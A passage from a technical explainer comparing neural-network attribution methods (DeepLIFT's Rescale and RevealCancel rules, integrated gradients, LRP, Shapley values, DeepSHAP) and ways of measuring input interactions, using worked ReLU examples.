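Second network: y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, the inputs to the two outer ReLUs are identical. When x₁ is below 1, neither input is positive, so both networks output 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

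For x = (3, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the first network, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1, so x₁ contributes 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ contributes −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In the second network, the outer ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. Here x₁ contributes 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ contributes −1.

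| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| ε-LRP, with biases taking a share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both networks, because it uses only the gradient, which depends only on the function. Rescale differs from it in the second network, where the outer ReLU's input starts at 0, dips to −1/3, and becomes positive only halfway along the integration path. The outer ReLU is off for half the path, but Rescale uses only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and so treats it as fully on.

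The paper makes the same criticism of LRP. The criticism is correct if biases receive no share of the relevance, since LRP then gives the same four numbers as DeepLIFT. The version of LRP in the table equals gradient×input, so it passes this test, though it fails others. Sarpong and Commey list Rescale as invariant in one table and as only conditionally invariant in another, but the example shows that it is not always invariant.

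Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. The argument for it is that an attribution divides credit for the output among the inputs, which doesn't involve hidden units. Training might reach either of two equivalent sets of weights depending on its random starting values, and it seems wrong for the explanation to depend on that. The paper traces DeepLIFT's failure to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not for ratios of finite differences. Its formula for this is mistaken, because in a single chain of units the intermediate differences cancel and the ratios multiply correctly. DeepLIFT can violate implementation invariance only when there are at least two inputs, because summation-to-delta gives a single input the whole change in output in any network.

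A common reply is that DeepLIFT is meant to depend on the network's structure. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes propagation methods as explaining the messages that units pass to each other, which depend on that structure. This reply rests on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies to neural networks. On this view, integrated gradients explains the function a network computes, while DeepLIFT explains how the network computes it.

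The example gives the reply some support, because the scores differ as a result of how each network applies the threshold of 1. The second network applies it to x₁ alone, so x₁ adds 2 to the outer ReLU's input and x₂ subtracts 1, which are exactly the DeepLIFT scores. The first network applies it to the combined total, and the Rescale rule spreads its effect over both inputs.

But this only justifies letting the scores depend on the calculation in some way, not in the particular way that DeepLIFT's do. The fullest account of how a network computed an output is a record of every activation, but that record doesn't determine how to divide the credit. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* also points out that such a record always exists and usually isn't illuminating. DeepLIFT divides the credit using its chain rule for multipliers, which is a convention.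 And someone who sees only the scores 2 and −1 can't tell that they reflect the position of a threshold.

Some structural differences shouldn't affect the explanation, such as whether a network stores two consecutive weighted sums separately or merges them into one. The 2022 paper's remedy is canonisation, rewriting the network in a standard form before explaining it. Some LRP rules need this for consecutive weighted sums, but DeepLIFT doesn't, because the sums' multipliers combine into exactly the merged weights. For the two networks above, though, there is no obvious standard form.

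So the reply works well for scores of hidden units, which by definition describe the network's calculation. It is weaker for scores of inputs, especially when comparing two models, because their scores might differ even if they behave identically. Computing integrated gradients with the same reference is a useful check, since any two networks that compute the same function have the same integrated gradients. For the same reason, the close agreement Ancona and colleagues found between the two methods suggests that the problem was small in most of the networks they tested.

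### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way of dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For a network, the players are the inputs. Let v(A) be the output when the inputs in a set A have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in v when i joins the inputs already switched on, over all orders of switching on the n inputs:

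φᵢ = Σ_A [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(A with i) − v(A)]

The sum runs over every set A of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |A| is the number of inputs in A. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in A come before i.

Suppose the network whose output levels off receives i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 0.5, and the reference is all zeros. The output is 0 when both inputs are set to zero, 1 with i₁ alone, 0.5 with i₂ alone, and 1 with both.

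| Order | Credit to i₁ | Credit to i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ first | 1 | 0 |
| i₂ first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give two thirds and one third here because the network has only one hidden layer. The Shapley value gives i₁ more because i₁ could have produced the whole output alone.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. Once the meaning of a missing input is fixed, the Shapley value is the only method of giving each input one number in which the scores add up to the output's change, a missing input gets zero, and the method is consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, its score doesn't fall. The pair of equivalent networks shows that DeepLIFT violates consistency. Each input adds the same amount to every combination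 in both networks, so applying consistency in both directions requires equal scores, but DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 1.5 in one network and 2 in the other. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* has its own uniqueness theorem, which favours integrated gradients. Averaging the gradient along any path from the reference to the input gives scores that add up correctly and don't depend on the implementation. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The Shapley value satisfies the same conditions by averaging over many paths, each of which changes one input at a time. The two methods divide joint effects differently, and the paper calls a preference between them "somewhat subjective". *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues,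 2021) rewrites fourteen attribution methods in a common form and also treats the division of joint effects as a central difference between them.

Shapley values are hard to calculate exactly in practice because the calculation needs the network's output for every subset of the inputs. That takes 2ⁿ runs, or about a million for 20 inputs. Sampling random orders of the inputs takes fewer runs but makes the scores noisy. Many of the runs also use mixtures of the actual input and the reference, which may look nothing like the training data.

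### DeepSHAP

Calculating Shapley values for a whole network takes a lot of computation, but calculating them for one component is often easy. Lundberg and Lee use this in DeepSHAP. For each component, the method calculates the Shapley values of the inputs and divides each by that input's difference from the reference to get a multiplier. It then uses DeepLIFT's chain rule to combine the multipliers.

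For a weighted sum, the Shapley value of input i is wᵢΔxᵢ, so the multiplier is wᵢ. A nonlinearity with one input has only one possible input order, so that input gets the whole change and the multiplier is Δy/Δx. These are DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. DeepSHAP can differ from DeepLIFT only at nonlinear components with several inputs, such as a maximum.

Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with three men who answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn $1 for each correct answer by the best of them, or $5 in total. Captum's rule for a maximum would give the first man all $5, whereas the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In a survey of 52 people, the most common answer agreed better with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT. Because the survey was about how people like to share a prize, it is weak evidence about how to explain a network.

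The original version used the average input as its single reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, showed that this is wrong for nonlinear models if the goal is to compare an input with a whole population. The correct method is to compute the scores separately for each reference and then average them. Take y = max(0, x − 10) at x = 15, with references of 0 and 20. The average reference is 10, which gives x a score of 5. Used separately, the two references give scores of 5 − 0 = 5 and 5 − 10 = −5, which average to 0. Zero is correct because the output at x = 15 equals the average output over the two references, which is also 5.

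With this averaging, a missing input takes its value from the references, regardless of which values the present inputs have. Another approach draws missing values only from data that match the present inputs. The two approaches can give different Shapley values when inputs are correlated, and DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley values from the first.

DeepLIFT only approximates Shapley values, because the Shapley value of a chain of components generally isn't the chained product of their Shapley values. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes the Rescale rule as treating all the inputs to a unit as one player. Rescale finds the exact Shapley value for the nonlinearity on its own, then divides it among the inputs in proportion to what each supplied, as though the nonlinearity were a straight line. Deeper networks add another error,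 because when only some of the inputs have been switched from their reference values, a hidden unit can take values other than the two recorded for the reference and the actual input.

The result is exact if every component is linear. Sarpong and Commey say that it is also exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single reference, but the levelled-off network is a counterexample, because DeepSHAP with Rescale gives its inputs two thirds and one third instead of their Shapley values of 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging over more references doesn't remove this kind of error, since each score in the average is approximate.

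The approximation makes DeepSHAP faster and lets it explain models in pieces. In 2021, Chen and colleagues simulated a bank whose lending model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. The bank can calculate how much the credit score contributed to its decision, divide by the score's difference from the reference, and send the resulting multiplier to the credit company. That company can then calculate how much each of its own model's inputs contributed, without either side revealing its model. In this test, DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than the two best-performing sampling methods, which also needed access to all the models at once.

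The calculation differs from DeepLIFT only when an intermediate quantity has a difference of zero. Chen and colleagues then set its multiplier to 0 instead of using the derivative. This hides any opposing effects that cancelled there.

They also acknowledge that DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, and recommend it mainly for debugging and finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with stronger guarantees to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly. They consider DeepSHAP a promising option for cases like the bank's, where neither is possible because the companies won't share their models.

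## What happens to the scores when inputs act jointly?

DeepLIFT gives each input one number, even when the output depends on a combination of inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using a small network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs:

h₁ = i₁ − i₂

h₂ = max(0, h₁)

o = i₁ − h₂

If i₁ is larger than i₂, h₂ is the difference between them, and subtracting it from i₁ gives an output of i₂. If i₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and the output is i₁.

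Suppose a network computes h₁ = i₁ − i₂, h₂ = ReLU(h₁) and the output i₁ − h₂. When the inputs change from a reference of (0, 0) to i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. This increase depends on both inputs, because setting either one back to 0 returns the output to 0. But the Rescale rule attributes the whole increase to i₂. Both h₁ and h₂ rise from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1. The input i₁ then contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The input i₂ lowers h₂ by 1, which raises the output by 1.

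Gradient×input gives the same scores, because the derivatives at (3, 1) are 0 for i₁ and 1 for i₂. Integrated gradients also gives i₁ a score of 0, because i₂ is always the smaller input on the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the derivatives never change.

| Method | Credit to i₁ | Credit to i₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
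| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switching off one input at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whether a score of 0 for i₁ is wrong depends on what the score is supposed to mean. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the same function and describes the smaller input as the critical one, which is fair in the sense that small changes to i₁ around 3 don't affect the output. But most readers would take a zero to mean that i₁ played no part, even though the output would be 0 without it.

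Shrikumar and colleagues call the result misleading because it ignores a dependency between the inputs. Rescale attributes the reduction in h₂ entirely to i₂, but i₂ can lower h₂ only because i₁ has raised it above zero. If i₁ were 0, h₂ would be 0 with or without i₂.

The scores also jump when the inputs change slightly. Rescale gives i₂ the full 2.9 at (3, 2.9) and gives i₁ the full 2.9 at (2.9, 3), although the output is the same at both points. DeepLIFT removes this kind of jump for a single ReLU with a bias, but it still occurs here under the Rescale rule.

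### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel deals with this by separating the inputs that push a nonlinearity up from those that push it down. Let x⁰ be the number going into the nonlinearity f on the reference. Let Δx⁺ be the sum of all the positive contributions to that number, and Δx⁻ the sum of all the negative ones. RevealCancel divides the change in the output y into two parts:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

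Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The first bracket in each line is the effect of adding one group of contributions when the other group is absent, and the second is the effect when the other group is already present. The rule averages the two, which makes Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ the Shapley values of a two-player game where one player is all the positive contributions and the other is all the negative ones. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ always add up to Δy, so summation-to-delta still holds.

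At the ReLU in the example, x⁰ is 0, Δx⁺ is 3 (from i₁) and Δx⁻ is −1 (from i₂):

Δy⁺ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 3) = −0.5

The multiplier is 2.5/3, or about 0.83, for the positive part and −0.5/−1, or 0.5, for the negative part. Under Rescale, both would be 1. Now i₁ contributes 3 directly and −2.5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0.5. i₂ contributes −0.5 to the ReLU, which the final subtraction turns into 0.5.

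The same calculation for other positive inputs gives each input half of the smaller value, so the jump disappears. At (3, 3), each input gets 1.5. Rescale's scores are not well defined at that point because the ReLU receives 0 in both runs. DeepLIFT then uses the derivative instead, and a ReLU has no single slope at 0. Software usually takes the slope to be 0, which would give i₁ all 3.

The case of equal inputs also shows why the Linear rule treats a Δ of 0 separately. At (3, 3), h₂ is 0 in both runs, but the positive and negative parts of its Δ are 1.5 and −1.5. The rule normally assigns both parts of a unit's Δ to either the positive or the negative side of the next unit, depending on the sign of the unit's whole contribution. When Δ is 0, that contribution has no sign, so Shrikumar and colleagues use half the weight for each side to keep both parts in the calculation.

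RevealCancel adds little computation. It requires two more values of f at each nonlinearity, f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) and f(x⁰ + Δx⁻), but still only a single backward pass.

RevealCancel only approximates the inputs' Shapley values, because it treats the positive and negative contributions at each nonlinearity as two players, however many inputs there are. Within each group, inputs share the credit in proportion to their contributions, as they do under Rescale. If all the contributions have the same sign, RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale. This happens in the levelled-off network, where both inputs push the ReLU down, so RevealCancel's scores differ from the Shapley values in the same cases as Rescale's.

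### When a unit stays off

Shrikumar and colleagues point out a drawback of considering the positive and negative contributions each in the absence of the other. Take a unit that switches on only above a threshold, y = max(0, x − 2), with a reference of x = 0. If the positive contributions to x add up to 3 and the negative ones to −2.5, then x is 0.5 and the unit is off for both the actual input and the reference. The Rescale multiplier is 0/0.5 = 0, so no input gets credit through this unit.

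Under RevealCancel, the positive contributions get 0.5 and the negative ones get −0.5, because the positive ones alone would have brought y to 1. These scores are useful if the negative inputs suppressed a pattern that the unit would otherwise have detected. But RevealCancel gives the same scores if values of x below 2 are just noise, in which case it spreads positive and negative scores over inputs that did nothing.

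Shrikumar and colleagues encountered both sides of this in an experiment on simulated DNA. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of two short patterns, one to which the protein GATA1 binds and one to which TAL1 binds. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It had three outputs, one for GATA1, one for TAL1 and one for both.

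The output for both patterns depends on them jointly, so each pattern should get credit for it. In sequences that contained both, gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. Using it in the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier, so the best combination was Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel after them. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the noise arises because the convolutional units act as pattern detectors, and the input to a detector that doesn't fire may be only noise.

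The evaluation compared the scores with the process that generated the labels, without checking which patterns the network relied on, so it is modest evidence that the scores describe the network. The best mixture of rules also varied between tasks. On handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse.

The DNA scores showed another kind of joint effect. When a sequence had several copies of the TAL1 pattern, they shared the credit for TAL1 being present, so each scored less than a single copy would have. A low score for one copy therefore didn't mean that the network had responded weakly to TAL1.

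According to a copy of the DeepLIFT authors' documentation on the code-hosting site GitLink, DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum lack RevealCancel. Someone who runs "DeepLIFT" in one of these libraries therefore gets Rescale's scores for the minimum of two inputs.

### Independent effects and interactions

The minimum of two inputs is an extreme case, because neither input has any effect without the other. Inputs more usually have a mixture of separate and joint effects. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of both cases by writing the network's output as a Taylor series around the reference. The series is a sum of terms, each a constant multiplied by powers of the inputs' differences from the reference, such as x₁²x₂ when the reference is zero.

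The change in the output is the sum of the inputs' independent effects and their interactions. Terms that contain only one input make up that input's independent effect, while terms that contain several inputs make up the interactions among them. An interaction term vanishes if any one of its inputs returns to its reference value.

Deng and colleagues prove that the total interaction among a set of inputs equals a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend. For two inputs, this is the change in output they produce together minus the changes each produces alone. The dividend can be calculated from the network's outputs alone, so it also works for networks without a Taylor series. For example, when the inputs to a minimum function change from a reference of (0, 0) to (3, 1), each input has an independent effect of 0 and their interaction is 1.

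Interactions can also be negative, as they are when inputs are redundant. In the levelled-off network with both inputs at 1, each input alone raises the output by 1, but together they also raise it by only 1, so the interaction is −1. Switching off one input at a time gives each input a score of 0 because the score combines the input's independent effect of 1 with the whole interaction of −1.

### How the methods divide an interaction

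Deng and colleagues argue that attribution methods differ mainly in the weights they use to share out these effects. Their example is a classifier that scores how much a scene looks like a study:

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. When all three objects are present, the score is 5. The book adds 3 on its own, and the interaction among all three adds 2.

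| Method | What each member gets of an interaction term | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off one input at a time (occlusion) | the whole term | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Gradient×input | the whole term, times the input's exponent | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | a share in proportion to the input's exponent | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Shapley value | an equal share | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |

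Occlusion counts the interaction three times, once for each object, so its scores add up to 9 instead of 5. The desk's score is still correct if the user wants to know what would happen without the desk, because removing it lowers the output by 2. But the scores can't be read as shares of the output.

The table's row for gradient×input differs from the 2023 paper, which classifies gradient×input as a method that leaves out interactions. The proof for gradient×input expands the function around the actual input, while the proofs for most other methods expand it around the reference. The first-order term for the book is 3 around the reference, but the derivative at the actual input is 3 + 2·1·1 = 5, which includes the interaction. So gradient×input picks up interactions, and in this example it counts them as many times as occlusion does.

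The choice of expansion point also changes how occlusion is described. In the 2021 version of the framework, Deng and colleagues expanded everything around the actual input and listed occlusion among the methods that don't consider interactions. Occluding the book moves only one input away from that point, so every term that involves a second input is zero. In the 2023 version, occlusion assigns the whole interaction to each input involved in it. The scores are the same in both versions, but whether an effect counts as independent or joint depends on the expansion point.

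Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on the study example because every exponent is 1. They differ on a term such as x₁²x₂x₃². Integrated gradients divides the term among the inputs in proportion to their exponents, giving them two fifths, one fifth and two fifths, while the Shapley value gives each input one third.

The 2021 paper gives a larger example, x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃², which equals 2,240 when x₁ = 10, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ about 1,593 and x₂ about 567, while the Shapley value gives them about 1,087 each. Deng and colleagues suggest integrated gradients for something like a joint investment, where whoever pays in more should get more back, and the Shapley value for neighbouring pixels, where a brighter pixel shouldn't get more credit.

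That advice doesn't quite follow from their own result, because the shares depend on the exponents, not the amounts. If the return on an investment is x₁x₂, integrated gradients splits it equally even when one partner put in 10 and the other 2. In the larger case, x₁ gets a larger share mainly because the term x₁³x₂, where x₁ has an exponent of 3, supplies 2,000 of the 2,240.

For the two DeepLIFT rules, this account covers one unit at a time, where a unit is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity. Rescale divides each term among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, as integrated gradients does. RevealCancel does the same when all the inputs in a term push the sum in the same direction. If they push in different directions, RevealCancel first gives half the term to the inputs pushing up and half to those pushing down, then divides each half by exponent. For example, if x₁ and x₃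 push up and x₂ pushes down in the term x₁x₂x₃², then x₂ gets 1/2 of the term, x₁ gets 1/6 and x₃ gets 1/3.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| RevealCancel | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

RevealCancel matches the Shapley value exactly for two inputs with contributions of opposite sign, which fits Deng and colleagues' description of it as closer to the Shapley value than Rescale. In this example, however, switching from Rescale to RevealCancel moves x₂'s score from a little below its Shapley value to well above it, because no other input's contribution has the same sign.

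They also list DeepSHAP as giving equal shares, as the Shapley value does. This holds if DeepSHAP treats a weighted sum and the nonlinearity after it as one component and computes exact Shapley values for the pair. The usual version treats them as two components, which gives the Rescale rule and so assigns shares by exponent.

### Does Rescale pass the fairness test?

Deng and colleagues use the framework to propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

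- The scores should cover nearly all of the terms in the Taylor series, leaving only a small remainder.
- No input should get credit for a term that it isn't part of.
- The credit given out for each term should add up to exactly that term.

By their assessment, gradient×input and basic LRP fail the first principle because they use only first-order terms. The αβ-rule of LRP fails the second because it can assign part of a term's effect to inputs that raise the output, even when the term contains only inputs that lower it. Occlusion fails the third because it counts interactions more than once. Rescale, RevealCancel, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and the Shapley value pass all three.

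For Rescale, this verdict has a weaker basis than it seems. The proof takes a single unit as the output and the units in the layer before it as the inputs. A network chains many such units together, and a fair division at every step doesn't guarantee a known division overall. Here are two ways to build the study classifier out of ReLUs:

First network: y = 3·book + 2·max(0, desk + lamp + book − 2)

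Second network: a = max(0, desk + lamp − 1), and y = 3·book + 2·max(0, a + book − 1)

The second network first checks for a desk with a lamp, then combines the result with the book. The two networks give the same output for all inputs between 0 and 1, and that output matches Deng and colleagues' formula when every input is 0 or 1.

With all three objects present and a reference of zeros, the ReLU in the first network has a multiplier of 1/3. Each object gets two thirds of a point from the interaction, as with the Shapley value. In the second network, both ReLUs have a multiplier of 1/2. The book gets half of the interaction, and the desk and the lamp share the other half through *a*.

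| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, first network | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Rescale, second network | 4 | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients, either network | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Shapley value, either network | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale here because every contribution is positive. The book gets twice as much of the interaction as the desk only because it enters the calculation one step later. Each unit divides its own terms by exponent, as the theorem requires, but the scores for the whole network do not follow that pattern.

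The experiments don't fill this gap. Deng and colleagues compared their formulas with the actual scores of seven methods, on a quadratic polynomial and a small sigmoid network for handwritten digits, and found average errors of at most 2.69%. They left out DeepLIFT and the other propagation methods because, they said, the theorems for those methods mainly describe single layers. They also used only first- and second-order terms, and made each reference by adding random noise to the input. A short series works well when the reference is close to the input, but a black image is usually much further away.

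ReLUs cause another problem because they are linear on either side of a kink at zero. If a unit is off at the reference, every term in its Taylor series around that reference is zero, even if the actual input turns the unit on. Deng and colleagues propose softplus as a smooth substitute, but they trained only sigmoid networks to compare the formulas with the scores.

Replacing ReLU with softplus works worst for units that switch on or off between the reference and the input, which are the ones where DeepLIFT differs from the gradient. The more closely softplus resembles ReLU, the less far past the switching point its Taylor series around the reference converges. Independent effects and interactions can still be defined in a ReLU network, because the Harsanyi dividend doesn't need derivatives. But credit for interactions can't be divided according to exponents, because there are no exponents.

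Even where the theorems apply in full, the principles leave the ratio of the split open. They require the members of an interaction to share all of it, and a split of 0 and 1 satisfies this as well as a split of 0.5 and 0.5. Take the function 2x₁x₂² − x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), with a reference of zeros. The output is 1, and it falls to 0 if either input is removed, so the whole output is an interaction. Dividing by exponent gives x₁ one third of the first term and two thirds of the second:

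x₁: ⅓ · 2 − ⅔ · 1 = 0

x₂: ⅔ · 2 − ⅓ · 1 = 1

Integrated gradients gives these scores. The method satisfies all three principles, but x₁ gets a score of zero even though the output depends on it, just as i₁ got zero in the network that computes the minimum. This happens because the principles apply to each term separately, and an input's shares of different terms can cancel.

Deng and colleagues found that methods that met all three principles were usually better at predicting how much the output falls when part of a digit is removed, and slightly better at locating objects in photographs. They don't claim that meeting them makes a method ideal. The principles are useful for catching errors such as counting an interaction three times, but they don't determine how much of the interaction should be assigned to each input.

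### The same scores for different networks

A method that divides interactions sensibly still adds each input's share to its independent effect and reports only the sum. Consider three networks with two inputs, both equal to 1, and a reference of (0, 0):

Sum: y = 0.5·i₁ + 0.5·i₂

Both needed: y = max(0, i₁ + i₂ − 1)

Either enough: y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

All three outputs rise from 0 to 1. Rescale, RevealCancel, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input a score of 0.5 in every network.

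| Network | Independent effects | Interaction | Scores | Fall in y if one input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both needed | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Either enough | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction between the inputs affects the scores for the last two networks. Without it, both scores would be 0 in one network and 1 in the other. But someone who sees only two scores of 0.5 can't identify the interaction, because they can't tell whether removing one input would halve the output, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged.

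This problem gets worse with more inputs. A network with n inputs can have 2ⁿ − 1 separate effects, including those of individual inputs, but an attribution summarizes them in only n scores. With 20 inputs, 20 scores summarize more than a million effects. To find out whether two inputs work together, a user has to compare the effect of changing both with the effects of changing each one alone.

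## How can an interaction between two inputs be measured directly?

The most direct way to measure an interaction takes four runs of the network. The user runs it with both inputs at their actual values, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither, giving each absent input its reference value. The interaction is

I = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

I is zero if each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. It is positive if the two inputs together add more than the sum of what each adds alone, and negative if they add less. I therefore distinguishes the three networks in which both inputs had a DeepLIFT score of 0.5.

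The formula gives "both" and "neither" the same sign, so I doesn't change if the actual input and the reference trade places. A geneticist who destroys two patterns in a DNA sequence gets the same I as one who inserts them into a sequence that lacks them, as long as both compare the same four sequences.

### More than two inputs

Most networks have many inputs, and the interaction measured between two of them can depend on the values of the others. For example, the classifier for scenes that look like a study is f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. Without a lamp, the interaction between the desk and the book is 3 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 0. With a lamp, it is 5 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 2. Both numbers are correct, because the desk and the book interact only when there is a lamp.

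The Harsanyi dividend separates these cases by giving every set of inputs its own number. Deng and colleagues write it as

H(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T)

The sum runs over every set T contained in S, including the empty set and S itself. In x_T, the inputs in T have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. For two inputs, this is the four-run difference. For three, it takes eight runs, and the result is the output with all three inputs, minus the outputs with each pair, plus the outputs with each single input, minus the output with none. For the study, this gives 5 − (3 + 3 + 0) + (3 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 2, while the dividend of each pair is 0.

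The dividends of all the sets, including those of single inputs, add up to the change in the output, so they count each joint effect exactly once. A four-run difference measured with the other inputs present equals the sum of the dividends of every set that contains the pair, which is why the desk and the book get 2 when the lamp is present.

Measuring one pair takes four runs, but covering every pair among n inputs takes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs, or 500,501 for 1,000 inputs. In DNA, each position also has three alternative letters, so the 19,900 pairs of positions in a 200-letter sequence allow 179,100 double mutations. Calculating every dividend takes 2ⁿ runs, as exact Shapley values do. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's four-run difference over the possible settings of the other inputs, which gives the desk and the book an interaction of 1. The number of runs needed to compute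 the index exactly also grows exponentially.

### The scale of the output

Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a gene's activity is 10 with neither of two DNA elements, 20 with either one alone and 40 with both. The interaction is 40 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 10. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because each element doubles the activity whether or not the other is present.

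*Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* found roughly this pattern in Enformer, a large network that predicts gene activity from DNA. The study combined 89 promoters, the stretches where cells start reading a gene, with 115 enhancers, which raise a gene's activity from a distance, in 32 surrounding sequences. Multiplying one strength for the promoter, one for the enhancer and one for the surroundings accounted for 77% of the variance in Enformer's predictions. Interactions measured in units of activity would appear throughout such a model, but many would shrink or disappear after taking logarithms. Interactions in a classifier can likewise depend on whether they are measured on its logit or its probability.

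### Changing one input and rescoring the others

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, use DeepLIFT itself to look for interactions. Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), scores a sequence, changes one input, scores the sequence again and records how far every other input's score moved:

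score of j given i = C(j, original sequence) − C(j, sequence with i changed)

Changing input i and recomputing the attributions once shows how i interacts with every other input. Covering every pair of n inputs therefore takes only n + 1 attributions, or 3n + 1 for DNA if all three alternative letters are tried at each position. The changed input can also be a motif, a short pattern of letters that a particular protein binds to. DFIM then replaces the whole motif with average letter frequencies and adds up the changes in score across the other motif.

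With two inputs, the drop in each one's score when the other returns to its reference value can be measured, and the two drops always add up exactly to the four-run difference, I. By summation-to-delta, the two original scores add up to f(both) − f(neither). Returning only the second input to its reference makes the first input's score f(first only) − f(neither), and returning only the first makes the second's score f(second only) − f(neither). Subtracting these two new scores from the original total leaves I.

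The interaction scores in the two directions don't have to be equal, though. In the network that computes the minimum of i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, the Rescale rule gives i₁ a score of 0 and i₂ a score of 1. Setting i₁ to 0 lowers i₂'s score from 1 to 0, which shows the whole interaction, but setting i₂ to 0 leaves i₁'s score at 0 and shows none of it. With RevealCancel, each direction shows 0.5. Greenside and colleagues note that their scores can differ by direction, and this example shows that the difference can come from the attribution rule alone. Both directions are therefore worth checking before concluding that two inputs don't interact. With more than two inputs, the exact link also no longer holds, because changing one input changes several scores at once.

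### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that an integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the inputs. Integrated gradients can therefore explain its own scores. If φᵢ(x) is the score of input i, the interaction between i and j is the part of φᵢ that integrated gradients credits to j:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ(x))

For two different inputs, this works out as

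Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

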